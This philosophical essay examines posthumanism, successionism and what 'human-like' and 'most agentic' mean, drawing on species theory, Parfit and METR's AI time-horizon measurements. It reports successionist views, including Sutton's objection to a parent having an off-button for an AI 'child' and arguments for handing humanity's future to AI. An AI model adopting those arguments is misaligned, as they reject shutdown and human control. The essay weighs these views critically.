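# Posthumanism and human-like form: should we expect, or preserve, the human in the most agentic intelligence?

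## What posthumanism claims, and the two questions about human form

Posthumanism is a family of views about what might come after humans, or about what is wrong with the idea of the human. It includes predictions about technology, programmes for changing people, and criticism of the way European philosophy has pictured "Man". A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is not human in some important respect. It could be a mind copied from a brain into a computer, a heavily re-engineered person, or an artificial intelligence.

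The subject involves two questions about human form. The first is a forecast about whether the most agentic intelligence will resemble humans in body, mind, values or descent. "Most agentic" here means best able to choose and pursue goals without direction, across varied situations and over long periods. The second is a question of value, about whether that intelligence ought to resemble humans. People often answer the two questions together, but an answer to one doesn't settle the other.

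*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation in San Francisco with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," the employee said, but saw no other way for things to go. A person can consistently be confident that nonhuman rule is coming and prefer something else.

The best future may also fail to happen. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told a New York symposium in 2025 that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing, as Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Even if Carson is right that this would be the best future, competing companies might still build independent agents, which would prevent it.

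The two questions constrain each other a little. If no human-like intelligence could stay ahead for long, nobody could carry out a duty to keep one ahead. People also decide which machines to build, so their values affect what happens. But some writers infer much more from these links than they support. One is Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, he describes e/acc as faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and he wants people to help the universe along. Even if the universe had such a drive, that would not show that helping it is good.

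### The varieties of posthumanism

Transhumanists hold that people may, or should, use technology to change themselves far beyond present human limits. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote that the human species can, "if it wishes, transcend itself". Huxley was thinking more of spiritual development than of machinery. The technological programme came later, from people who froze bodies in the hope of reviving them and from Californian futurists of the 1980s and 1990s. In 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association.

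Bostrom's 2006 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" makes the representative claim that some posthuman lives would be very good for the people who lived them. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the essay's description of a 170th birthday, at which the reader feels stronger than ever and has invented new art forms to suit new mental capacities. The description is addressed to people alive now and imagines them living to enjoy this future.

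Not every transhumanist envisions such a personal future. According to Farman, transhumanists present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, continuing a human habit of tool use as old as the species, but they also predict a break after which machine intelligence makes humans obsolete. Both views rest on the belief that a mind is fundamentally information, so it could run on another substrate (the material in which a mind runs, such as living tissue or silicon). Anyone who accepts this will see the enhanced person and the independent machine as more alike than they appear.

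Critical posthumanism, by contrast, is an academic movement whose members reject the idea of the human as a separate, central and self-contained kind of being. Farman sets out two complaints behind it. The first is that the humanists' supposedly universal human left people out. Men barred women from politics, claiming that women were less rational, and Europeans used a similar picture of the human to justify slavery and colonial rule. The second is that humanists treated people as an exception to nature, which encouraged them to exploit the rest of it. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) is part of this movement. According to Gomel's hostile account in *The End of Humanism*, it opens with a critique of anthropocentrism and of the classical ideal of "Man".

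In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued that people had already begun to picture themselves as posthuman, as patterns of information that merely happen to have bodies. Hayles welcomed some of this change but objected to the idea that the body is optional. Transhumanists who hope to upload their minds disagree with that objection, although both camps use the word "posthuman" and think the old picture of the human is finished. Writing in this tradition can sound like prophecy even when its subject is how we define the human. Herbrechter's *Human Retrospective*, for example, offers a mock dictionary entry in which "human" is an obsolete word for an extinct species, as a joke about the definition rather than a prediction of extinction.

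Critical posthumanists therefore give little direct help with either question about form, but they do give a reason to be careful in asking them. If the human has no clear boundary, then "will it be human-like?" is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect.

Speculative posthumanism is the claim that technology could produce nonhuman successors to humanity, whether or not that would be good. The philosopher David Roden gives the fullest account in *Posthuman Life*. Present humans live inside a large system of tools, institutions, crops and machines that depend on people and on which people depend. For Roden, a being becomes posthuman when technical change has made it able to live and act outside that system, whatever it looks like. A strange-looking cyborg who still needs human hospitals and human customers is therefore not posthuman, but a machine with a familiar face and manner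 could be if it operates independently of human purposes.

Roden adds that people may be unable to know what such beings would be like before any exist. This would make both questions hard to answer, because forecasters would have little evidence and anyone judging the successors in advance would have no example to examine.

Successionists hold that AI should, or may rightly, take over from humanity, not merely that it could. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view, and Vox describes its adherents as seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir and thinking it wrong to hold the machines down, or even to align them with human values. Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, is a prominent successionist. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an interview in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the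 wrong thing. On the prospect of AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

Sutton's remark removes one objection to human extinction but gives no reason to want it, so "may rightly" is a much weaker claim than "should". Coverage of the subject tends to blur this difference. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* mostly describes people who are untroubled by the prospect rather than hoping for it.

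Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises events on the subject, defends the stronger claim. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it "determine the future path of life itself" (quoted from a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Because power alone would not qualify a machine, Faggella can welcome succession in principle and still dread the successor that companies are likely to build.

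Writers use these labels inconsistently. Vox uses "posthumanists" for people who want humanity to give rise to descendants that leave it behind altogether, a view close to successionism and almost unrelated to Braidotti's.

### Transforming humanity or building something else

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley futurism, thinks the word "successionism" is misleading. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) separates two routes to a posthuman future. On the first, people enhance themselves, merge with machines or move their minds into computers, so the posthumans are altered versions of present humans. On the second, engineers build autonomous superintelligences from scratch, which displace humanity much as an invasive species displaces an island's native species. Only the second route fits the usual definition of successionism. Torres places Sam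 Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the first because Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

The routes differ in descent, meaning an unbroken chain of reproduction, copying or gradual change that links a later being to present humans. This distinction does not cover what happens to people who do not change, so Torres uses another pair of terms for that. Supporters of the "coexistence view" want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, while supporters of the "replacement view" want posthumans to exist instead of them.

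The two distinctions are independent of each other. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. That would transform a few people and, apparently, mean the end of the rest. A researcher from a major AI company, who was also there, was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. This is replacement by separate beings, with a weak claim that they would inherit something from us. Either route could also allow coexistence. Some people could upload themselves while their neighbours carry on as before, or independent AIs could run the world with humans still living in it.

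Torres doubts that coexistence would last. In a world run by posthumans, the argument goes, ordinary humans would have no economic, scientific or political use but would still consume resources that posthumans could use for their own purposes, so posthumans would have no reason to keep them. The argument has some force, since unequal power has often gone badly for the weaker side. But it assumes that posthumans would value humans only for their usefulness, and people already spend money protecting animals that are of no use to them. Whether posthumans would protect humans in the same way depends on their values, which are uncertain.

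Torres relies on the same assumption when calling both camps "pro-extinctionist". Torres grants that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out, but still includes him because he has written hopefully about digital minds, which Torres expects to lead to extinction. A forecast of what a policy would cause does not show that its supporters want that result, though they would bear considerable responsibility for it if the forecast is right.

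### Control and experience

Successionism also has two levels. Control successionists think that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Experiential successionists think that the experiences that make the world good or bad need not be human. They think a universe with AIs but no people or other organic life could have moral worth and could be better than a human one.

Control successionism ranges from mild to extreme. The mild versions concern institutions, such as the idea that an AI nobody could bribe might make possible a better kind of government than today's bureaucracies staffed by people. Someone who doesn't want humanity superseded could accept that. The most extreme version holds that humans are the wrong sort of being to make choices at all, even about their own lives, and that AIs should decide on their own initiative.

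Much of the public argument in late 2026 concerned control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "AI handoverism" for the belief that humans should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as writing that the right instruction to a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence would be "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Supporting such a handover does not by itself commit anyone to a world without people, because a supporter could expect the AI to fill the universe with happy humans.

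Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, sees the danger at the experiential level. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, might gamble with human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Experiential successionism combines three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that an AI could have experiences that matter, a view open to anyone who worries about mistreating AIs. The second goes further and holds that a world of AIs alone could be better than a world with humans. The third is that it would be right to bring about such a world at the expense of the people now alive, which does not follow from the first two.

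### From "mind children" to the dispute of 2026

*Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and eventual heirs. In 2015, by a much-repeated account, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk would not agree that digital minds should take over. Verdon's e/acc movement followed in 2022, with, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Faggella held a "Worthy Successor" symposium in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, which WIRED reported in June 2025, and another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, where the guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Vox. On October 5, 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition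 for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program whose only job is to start a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the reply of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. The post can be read that way, though Musk did not say in it what should happen to humans afterwards. In the following weeks, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supported handing control to AI, and Williams argued that Amodei's writings and his colleagues' statements suggested otherwise.

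It is hard to say how many people hold these views. Vox calls successionism influential and no longer fringe, but its main evidence is who attended an invitation-only event, and some of those guests rejected the label. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there saw handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression and covers only support for giving up control. Support for a future without humans is presumably much lower.

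### "No eternal hominid kingdom"

The word "hominid", which appears in one slogan in this debate, has a broad sense and a narrow one. In current usage, which the Swiss technical university EPFL follows in its entry on human evolution, the hominid family includes all the great apes, among them gorillas, orangutans and humans. Older and more popular writing often uses the word only for humans and their extinct close relatives, a group that biologists now usually call hominins. Discover's *It's about inevitability* uses the narrow sense when it quotes a description of humanity as "a single surviving twig" of the hominid bush.

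"Eternal Hominid Kingdom" is Faggella's phrase for the hope that humans, or anything like them, could stay in charge for ever. He dismisses this hope as a fantasy because no form of life keeps its place for ever. The word "hominid" helps his case, because it makes the reader think of one ape among others, while "human" might have brought to mind a friend or a daughter.

Taken literally, the slogan claims less than it seems to. Biologists classify by ancestry, so the living descendants of hominids are hominids however much they change. A lineage of re-engineered people could therefore go on ruling without breaking the hominid line, whereas rule by separately built AIs would break it. "Kingdom" also refers to rule, so the kingdom would end if humans lost control of the world, even if they lived on in it for a very long time.

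## Four things "human-like" can mean

"Human-like" can mean four things here, namely similar to humans in body, in mental organisation or in values, or descended from them. A lineage of re-engineered people could last for millions of years, and its last members might resemble present humans less than a chimpanzee does. They would still be hominids by descent, so whether to call them human-like depends on which meaning is used.

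A body can resemble a human one in how it looks or in what it can do. Giubilini (2026), in *Some reflections on "Prosthetic Bodies"*, points out that people judge bodies by both standards and that the two sometimes overlap. Anatomical illustrators of the 18th and 19th centuries, for instance, modelled health on the male bodies of classical Greek sculpture, although the average healthy person looked quite different. A shop mannequin resembles a human only in appearance, while a three-fingered robot arm that can peel an orange does so only in function. Neither standard determines whether someone is human, since a person who loses a hand and wears a hook is as human as before.

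Mental organisation is how a mind is built and works, including the concepts it uses, how it remembers and reasons, and whether it forms a single self. Humans forget most of what happens to them, attend to a few things at a time and live one life each. A mind that could split into a thousand copies and later merge their memories would be organised differently from ours, even if it were kind.

A being's values are the things it wants to pursue or protect for their own sake. Humans disagree about values, so a being's values are human-like if they fall within or near the range found among people. Knowing what people value isn't enough, since a being can understand what others care about without caring about it too, as a good swindler does with victims.

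Descent, the unbroken chain linking a later being to present humans, is strictly speaking a historical connection rather than a resemblance. A being could descend from us without resembling us at all.

### Six test cases

The table applies the four senses to six cases. "Open" means that the description of the case doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Body | Mental organisation | Values | Descent |
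|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot with alien goals | Yes, in looks and movement | Open | No | No |
| Uploaded human brain | No, unless someone gives it a robotic or simulated one | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | Yes, by copying |
| Language model trained on human text | No | In part | In part | Doubtful |
| Gene-edited descendant a million years on | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| Alien with a human-like ethic | No | Open | Yes | No |
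| Corporation | No | In part | In part | No, though its members have it |

These cases show that three of the senses can occur alone. The robot has only a human-like body if its mind is as strange as its goals. The alien may share only an ethic with us, and the descendant may keep only its human ancestry. Mental organisation could also occur alone. Engineers could build a machine to the general plan of a human mind, with our kind of memory and a single self, but copy no particular person, put it in a box and give it a passion for counting grains of sand.

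All this shows only what is possible, and in practice the four senses may tend to occur together. A creature that had to raise helpless young, for example, might come to value something like loyalty. We would need evidence to know how strong such links are.

The language model is the hardest case to classify. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the program predicts human writing well, then train it further to behave as they want. The resulting model uses human concepts fluently, but many copies can run at once, each in a separate conversation, and it is unclear which of them, if any, would count as a self. It can also state human values and often acts on them, but this is weaker evidence that it holds them than it would be for a person, because the same training could teach a system to imitate values it lacks.

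People disagree most about whether language models are human-like by descent. The AI company researcher at the New York symposium who thought that the human spirit would live on in AIs was treating training on human text as a kind of inheritance. Something does pass from people to the model, and children also acquire much of what makes them who they are by learning from what others say. But training copies patterns in what people wrote, not a person, and a library preserves human writing more exactly without being anyone's descendant. A language model probably has a cultural ancestry but no personal or biological one. Whether that is enough depends on why someone cares about descent.

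Corporations are hard to classify because they are made of people. Every clerk and director is human in all four respects, but the corporation has no body of its own, and its memory is scattered among files and people who may resign. It can follow a policy for decades that none of its staff would choose for themselves, such as selling a product they keep away from their own children. A system made of humans can therefore be much less human-like than its parts. Some likeness remains because every decision passes through human minds, and people sometimes refuse, object or leak documents. If the owners replaced the staff with machines, that likeness might disappear too.

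### Is a much-changed descendant still human?

The descendant a million years from now would clearly have human ancestry. Whether it would be human depends on what makes a species the same species over time.

Biologists long ago gave up on defining a species, including ours, by a list of traits that all its members have and nothing else has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why. Mutation and genetic reshuffling can remove any trait from some future member of a species, and a single exception is enough to show that the trait wasn't essential. A baby born without the capacity to reason or to form social bonds, for example, is still a human baby. Unrelated species also evolve similar traits, as primates and pandas did with their thumbs.

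Biologists haven't agreed even on what defines *Homo*, the genus that includes our species. Tattersall (2016), in *The Genus Homo*, recounts that Linnaeus, the founder of modern classification, gave defining features for every other genus but wrote only "know thyself" for ours. Large brains helped define *Homo* until researchers included *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species known from South African fossils. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *Rethinking Human Taxonomy* (2026), the palaeontologist Ian Towle now proposes to move all our relatives of the past four or five million years into *Homo*. This would add apelike creatures that walked upright to our genus without any change in what we know about them.

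Tattersall thinks species are less arbitrary than genera, because a species is roughly the largest population within which organisms breed freely. That test works well enough for creatures alive at the same time, but we can't use it to determine whether we belong to the same species as someone born a million years from now.

In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is a single historical thing, an "individual" in the philosopher's sense, with a proper name, like France or Napoleon. On this view, organisms are parts of a species, as cells are parts of a body, and the species has no defining traits. Ghiselin compared species to business firms. A firm can change its products, its premises and its whole staff and still be the same firm.

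Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), argued for the same view based on the role species play in evolution.

1. Species are the things that evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection can make a rare trait common in a species only if parents pass the trait on to offspring.
3. Passing on traits requires a causal chain from each generation to the next, which ties a species to one stretch of space and time.
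4. Kinds such as copper have no such tie, since copper could turn up anywhere in the universe at any time.
5. So a species is a historical individual and not a kind.

This has some odd consequences. In an example from UC San Diego lecture slides, something that walks and quacks like a duck is not a duck if it did not hatch from one. Likewise, beings on a distant planet with no connection to ours could not be people, even if they looked like us and spoke English. The alien in the table would therefore not be human, however good its ethic, and a descendant would not stop being human merely by changing.

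The philosopher Richard Boyd and others defend a rival view, on which a species is a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, along with the causes that keep them together. Dogs mostly have four legs and two eyes because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures. No single trait is essential, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. Anyone who knows that Sparky is a dog can still predict with better than even odds that Sparky has four legs. Boyd counts ancestry among the causes that maintain the cluster, but he holds that whether two groups belong to the same species ultimately depends on similarity.

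The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to Boyd's theory. First, the theory explains the similarities within a species better than the lasting differences, such as those between males and females or between a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. Second, the causes that produce a species' traits vary across places and times. Biologists usually say that creatures with different traits, shaped by different causes, belong to one species because they share a lineage. This is strong evidence for Ghiselin and Hull's view as an account of how biologists use the word "species".

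Suppose gene editing has changed the descendant's skin, senses, emotions and lifespan so much that knowing it came from humans would no longer help anyone predict what it was like. On the cluster view, it is no longer human, though there was probably no exact moment when it stopped being human. On the view that species are individuals, it may still be human because the lineage continued.

"May" is necessary because people who classify by lineage disagree about when a species ends. Frozen Evolution's *Species cladistic* describes the cladistic concept, in which a species lasts from one branching of its lineage to the next, or to extinction, however much it changes in between. By this definition, if all of humanity altered itself together for a million years, the result would still be *Homo sapiens*. Other biologists divide a single changing lineage into successive species, called chronospecies.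 Frozen Evolution's *Speciation branching* explains that they call the end of an earlier one "pseudoextinction" because the species has turned into another without dying out. Ernst Mayr similarly fitted the human fossil record into three successive species of *Homo* in 1950.

Under the cladistic concept, a species ends when it splits in two. If settlers on another planet edited their genes until they formed a separate species, the people on Earth would also belong to a new species, even if they had not changed at all. Nobody would mourn the end of *Homo sapiens* in that case. Biologists have good reasons for their rules, but the rules were not meant to tell us what is worth keeping. Someone who wants the future to be human has to decide whether they want an unbroken lineage, familiar traits or both.

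### The survival of a person and the survival of a species

Some people care less about whether the species survives than about whether they and their families do. Either can happen without the other. Everyone alive today could die of old age while the species continued through their children, as has happened many times before. If everyone instead moved their minds into computers and destroyed their bodies, the biological species would end, but perhaps every person would survive.

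That "perhaps" depends on what survival is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be Parfit, and nothing favours one over the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say Parfit had lived through it. He thought a double success could hardly be as bad as death, and concluded that being the very same person is not what matters in survival.

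Parfit thought that psychological connection is what matters in survival. Some connections are direct, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention. Others run through overlapping chains. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being eight, but she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being forty, and so on back. Direct connections can be many or few, so on this account what matters in survival can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Parfit also thought that the cause of the connections made no difference, so an accurate upload would be about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers who think that a person is a living organism reject this. They hold that the person dies when the brain does and that the upload is only a very good copy.

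Parfit's idea may also apply to humanity, in which case our species could survive to some degree. The million-year descendant might share almost nothing with us directly, but be linked to us by a chain in which each generation closely resembled the one before. The question "Has humanity survived?" might then have no yes-or-no answer, even for someone who knew all the facts.

The comparison is limited, though, because a species has no experiences. Personal survival matters to us in large part because we can look forward to tomorrow or dread it, which a species can't do. If a species' survival matters, it must be because of the lives its members lead, or because of things that people value and hope will continue, such as languages, friendships or unfinished work. We can't tell from Parfit's argument which of these count.

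### Roden's "wide human"

So far "human" has meant a kind of organism or a kind of person, but Roden also uses it more broadly. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he calls members of *Homo sapiens* "narrowly" human. He uses "Wide Human" for the whole system of people and their tools, animals and institutions, which a posthuman would be able to live outside. Anything that depends on this system and contributes to it is a wide human, including a toothbrush or a mobile phone.

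Roden has two reasons for this. First, technology and culture helped shape our bodies and minds. Dairy farming, which began around 10,000 BC, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. Early uses of symbols may have favoured brains that were good at learning language. We still rely on written numerals and taught methods to do long division on large numbers. Second, successors could come from anywhere in the system, including a laboratory where no one's genes or brain are involved. He therefore speaks of "wide descent", which covers artificial intelligences and synthetic life forms as well as children and uploads.

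N. Katherine Hayles concludes that we are already posthuman, as Gardels (2026) reports in *We Are Already Post-Human*. She thinks that people have always been entangled with their surroundings, down to the bacteria in their guts, and now share thinking and decisions with computers they could not do without. For Roden, this same dependence keeps both us and our computers inside the human system, so neither is posthuman yet. The two largely agree about the facts but use "posthuman" to mean different things.

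Wide descent is too broad to be a useful measure of likeness. Any machine built by engineers on Earth, or by such machines in turn, would have it, so the most agentic intelligence would be our descendant unless it came from another planet. Roden uses wide descent only to say where posthumans would come from, without guessing what they would be like. The narrower sense of descent in the table depends on what passes along the chain, and a human engineer's blueprint passes on much less than a copied brain.

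The wide definition of the human is more useful as a warning against picturing the human as a bare organism. Someone who wants to preserve humanity presumably wants more than a few thousand healthy people with no language and no memory of any culture, though the narrow definition would count that as complete success.

### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

These disagreements might suggest that there is no real boundary between human and posthuman. James Hughes, a transhumanist who has long argued for democratic control of enhancement technology, calls the boundary arbitrary in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). He is replying to the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement because he thinks our values are tied to the kind of being we are. Hughes answers that we could say we crossed the boundary when our ancestors mastered fire, or when we started storing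 our lives in the cloud. "Our species" may or may not include the other hominids our ancestors killed or absorbed. People have since adopted eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs, and none of these produced a new species with interests of its own. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and a gene therapy that slows her ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and grieves.

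Hughes is right that nobody can point to an exact line. Even ordinary species lack sharp boundaries, because separating lineages may go on exchanging genes for millions of years. Roden has the same problem with his own boundary, and in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) he concedes that his theory has no criteria for telling when something has left the human system.

But a blurred boundary can still separate clear cases. Day turns into night at no particular minute, yet noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Our own ancestry shows that small steps can add up. Every child in the line that led to us was much like its parents and belonged to the same species, but our ancestors of three million years ago were small creatures with ape-sized brains whom nobody would mistake for modern people. Eyeglasses and vaccines did not take us across a boundary, but that is therefore only weak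 evidence that a long series of much larger changes never would.

Hughes's main worry in the essay is superintelligent machines, which he regards as truly alien. He contrasts them with a neighbour who has a pacemaker, and that contrast makes sense only if he too accepts that some beings fall clearly on one side. He also calls billionaires the posthumans who are already here. This may be a fair comment on their power, but billionaires are human-like in body, mind and descent, and greed is well within the range of human values.

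The same essay has a better argument, which doesn't rely on vagueness. Hughes thinks a being's admission to our political community should depend on whether it is conscious, can live with us as a rough equal and shares a morality that both sides can understand. If Hughes is right, being human matters much less than people suppose, however sharp or blurred the boundary is. This is a claim about value, so the reply about noon and midnight doesn't refute it.

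Some of the apparent arbitrariness also comes from asking about all four kinds of likeness at once. An upload of someone who died last week has no human body but keeps nearly everything else, while a distant descendant might have a body much like ours and a mind we couldn't follow. No single line could classify both correctly, because they differ from us in different ways. It is easy to answer the narrower questions of whether the upload has a human body and whether the descendant has human ancestors.

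## What "most agentic" means, and whether the most agentic intelligence inherits the future

People often confuse agency, the capacity to choose and pursue goals without direction, with intelligence, consciousness, power or moral status, and some arguments for succession switch from one of these to another without justification.

Intelligence is skill at working things out, and a system can have a lot of it without choosing what to work on. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't have decided to play a different game. Consciousness is having experiences, and it doesn't require the ability to plan, since a newborn baby feels hunger and pain but can't plan anything. Planning may not require consciousness either, since a company can pursue a plan for thirty years and presumably feels nothing.

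Power is the ability to bring things about. A child who inherits a shipping line has power but little agency, and a prisoner with almost no power can show a lot of agency by spending ten years preparing an escape. A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. A mouse probably has some. A state is a far more capable agent than a mouse, but when East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, any victims were people, not the state. So the most agentic being need not be the cleverest, the most powerful or the one whose welfare matters most.

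### Recognising an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent whenever this helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. To guess a chess program's next move, we assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. The stance also works for cats and companies, because it doesn't depend on what something is made of.

The stance can fit too many things. A rock the exact size of a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, and someone could describe it as trying to do so. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example against a formal version of Dennett's idea. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm fits this definition because it will change its price if it learns that its customers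 have become more sensitive to price, but the rock does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe got wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. A clockwork mouse that always tries to go right would do as well as a real one. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, the two chances swap. A real mouse that has had time to learn will try to go left, while the clockwork mouse will keep trying to go right.

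A thermostat alone isn't an agent under this test, because if someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by trial and reward the same way, because such programs stop adapting once training ends. Today's AI agents are harder to classify. Training has fixed their internal settings, but they read error messages and try something else when a command fails, so they seem to pass the test for any change they can notice.

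Dennett's stance and the adaptation test help to identify agents, but neither measures how agentic something is. For example, a mouse and a prime minister both pass the adaptation test.

### Why agents are hard to rank

An agent may have many goals or one, plan for decades or minutes, act independently or on instructions, and have a large or small effect. A recent achievement in mathematics shows that an agent can rank very high on one of these dimensions and very low on another.

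On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents took 24 days to rewrite it as about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and yielded a new result in group theory.

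The actor here was a collective of dozens of agents, and it was far from independent, since Axiom's staff chose the theorem and directed the agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the initial blueprint given to the agents. If the theorem had turned out not to be worth the trouble, the staff would have had to notice and stop. As with the thermostat, the agents and their directors together make a more complete agent than the machines alone. Anthropic used dozens of agents in a similar way to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems in the process.

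| Actor | Breadth of goals | Length of planning | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Very wide | Decades | High, within the limits of law and money | Usually small |
| State | Wide | Years to decades, with interruptions | High, though it depends on officials and taxpayers | Very large |
| Market | None of its own | None of its own, though traders plan ahead | Often nobody directs it | Very large |
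| Axiom's AI team | One theorem | 24 days | Low | Large within one field |

The order depends on which column matters most. States and markets rank first by effect, but an ordinary person ranks ahead of Axiom's team in breadth and independence.

States also raise the question of what counts as one agent. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) recalls that in 2010 one US government agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. A state can have enormous resources and still be worse than a person at pursuing a single aim.

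In a market, farmers, shippers and grocers each adjust to prices, and food reaches the city although none of them set out to feed it. The traders pass the adaptation test, but the market probably isn't an agent, because it doesn't adjust its behaviour to reach any outcome. It can still shape people's lives more than any single trader does, so the thing with the most influence over the future might not be an agent.

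### How long a task AI agents can complete

The best-known measure of AI agents is the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks and measures each task's length by how long human experts take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Because length is measured in human time, a model with a 40-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 40 hours.

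*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, the longest tasks models could complete took a person about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

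The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with each multiple of task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

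Real work is often messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

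METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of agency, and a time horizon hardly measures it, because the testers have already chosen the goal. AI agents are quickly becoming able to plan further ahead, but there is less evidence about their independence, partly because so few people have tried to measure it.

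### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton thinks that if a machine, or team of machines, becomes the most capable agent, control of the future will pass to it. He set out the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

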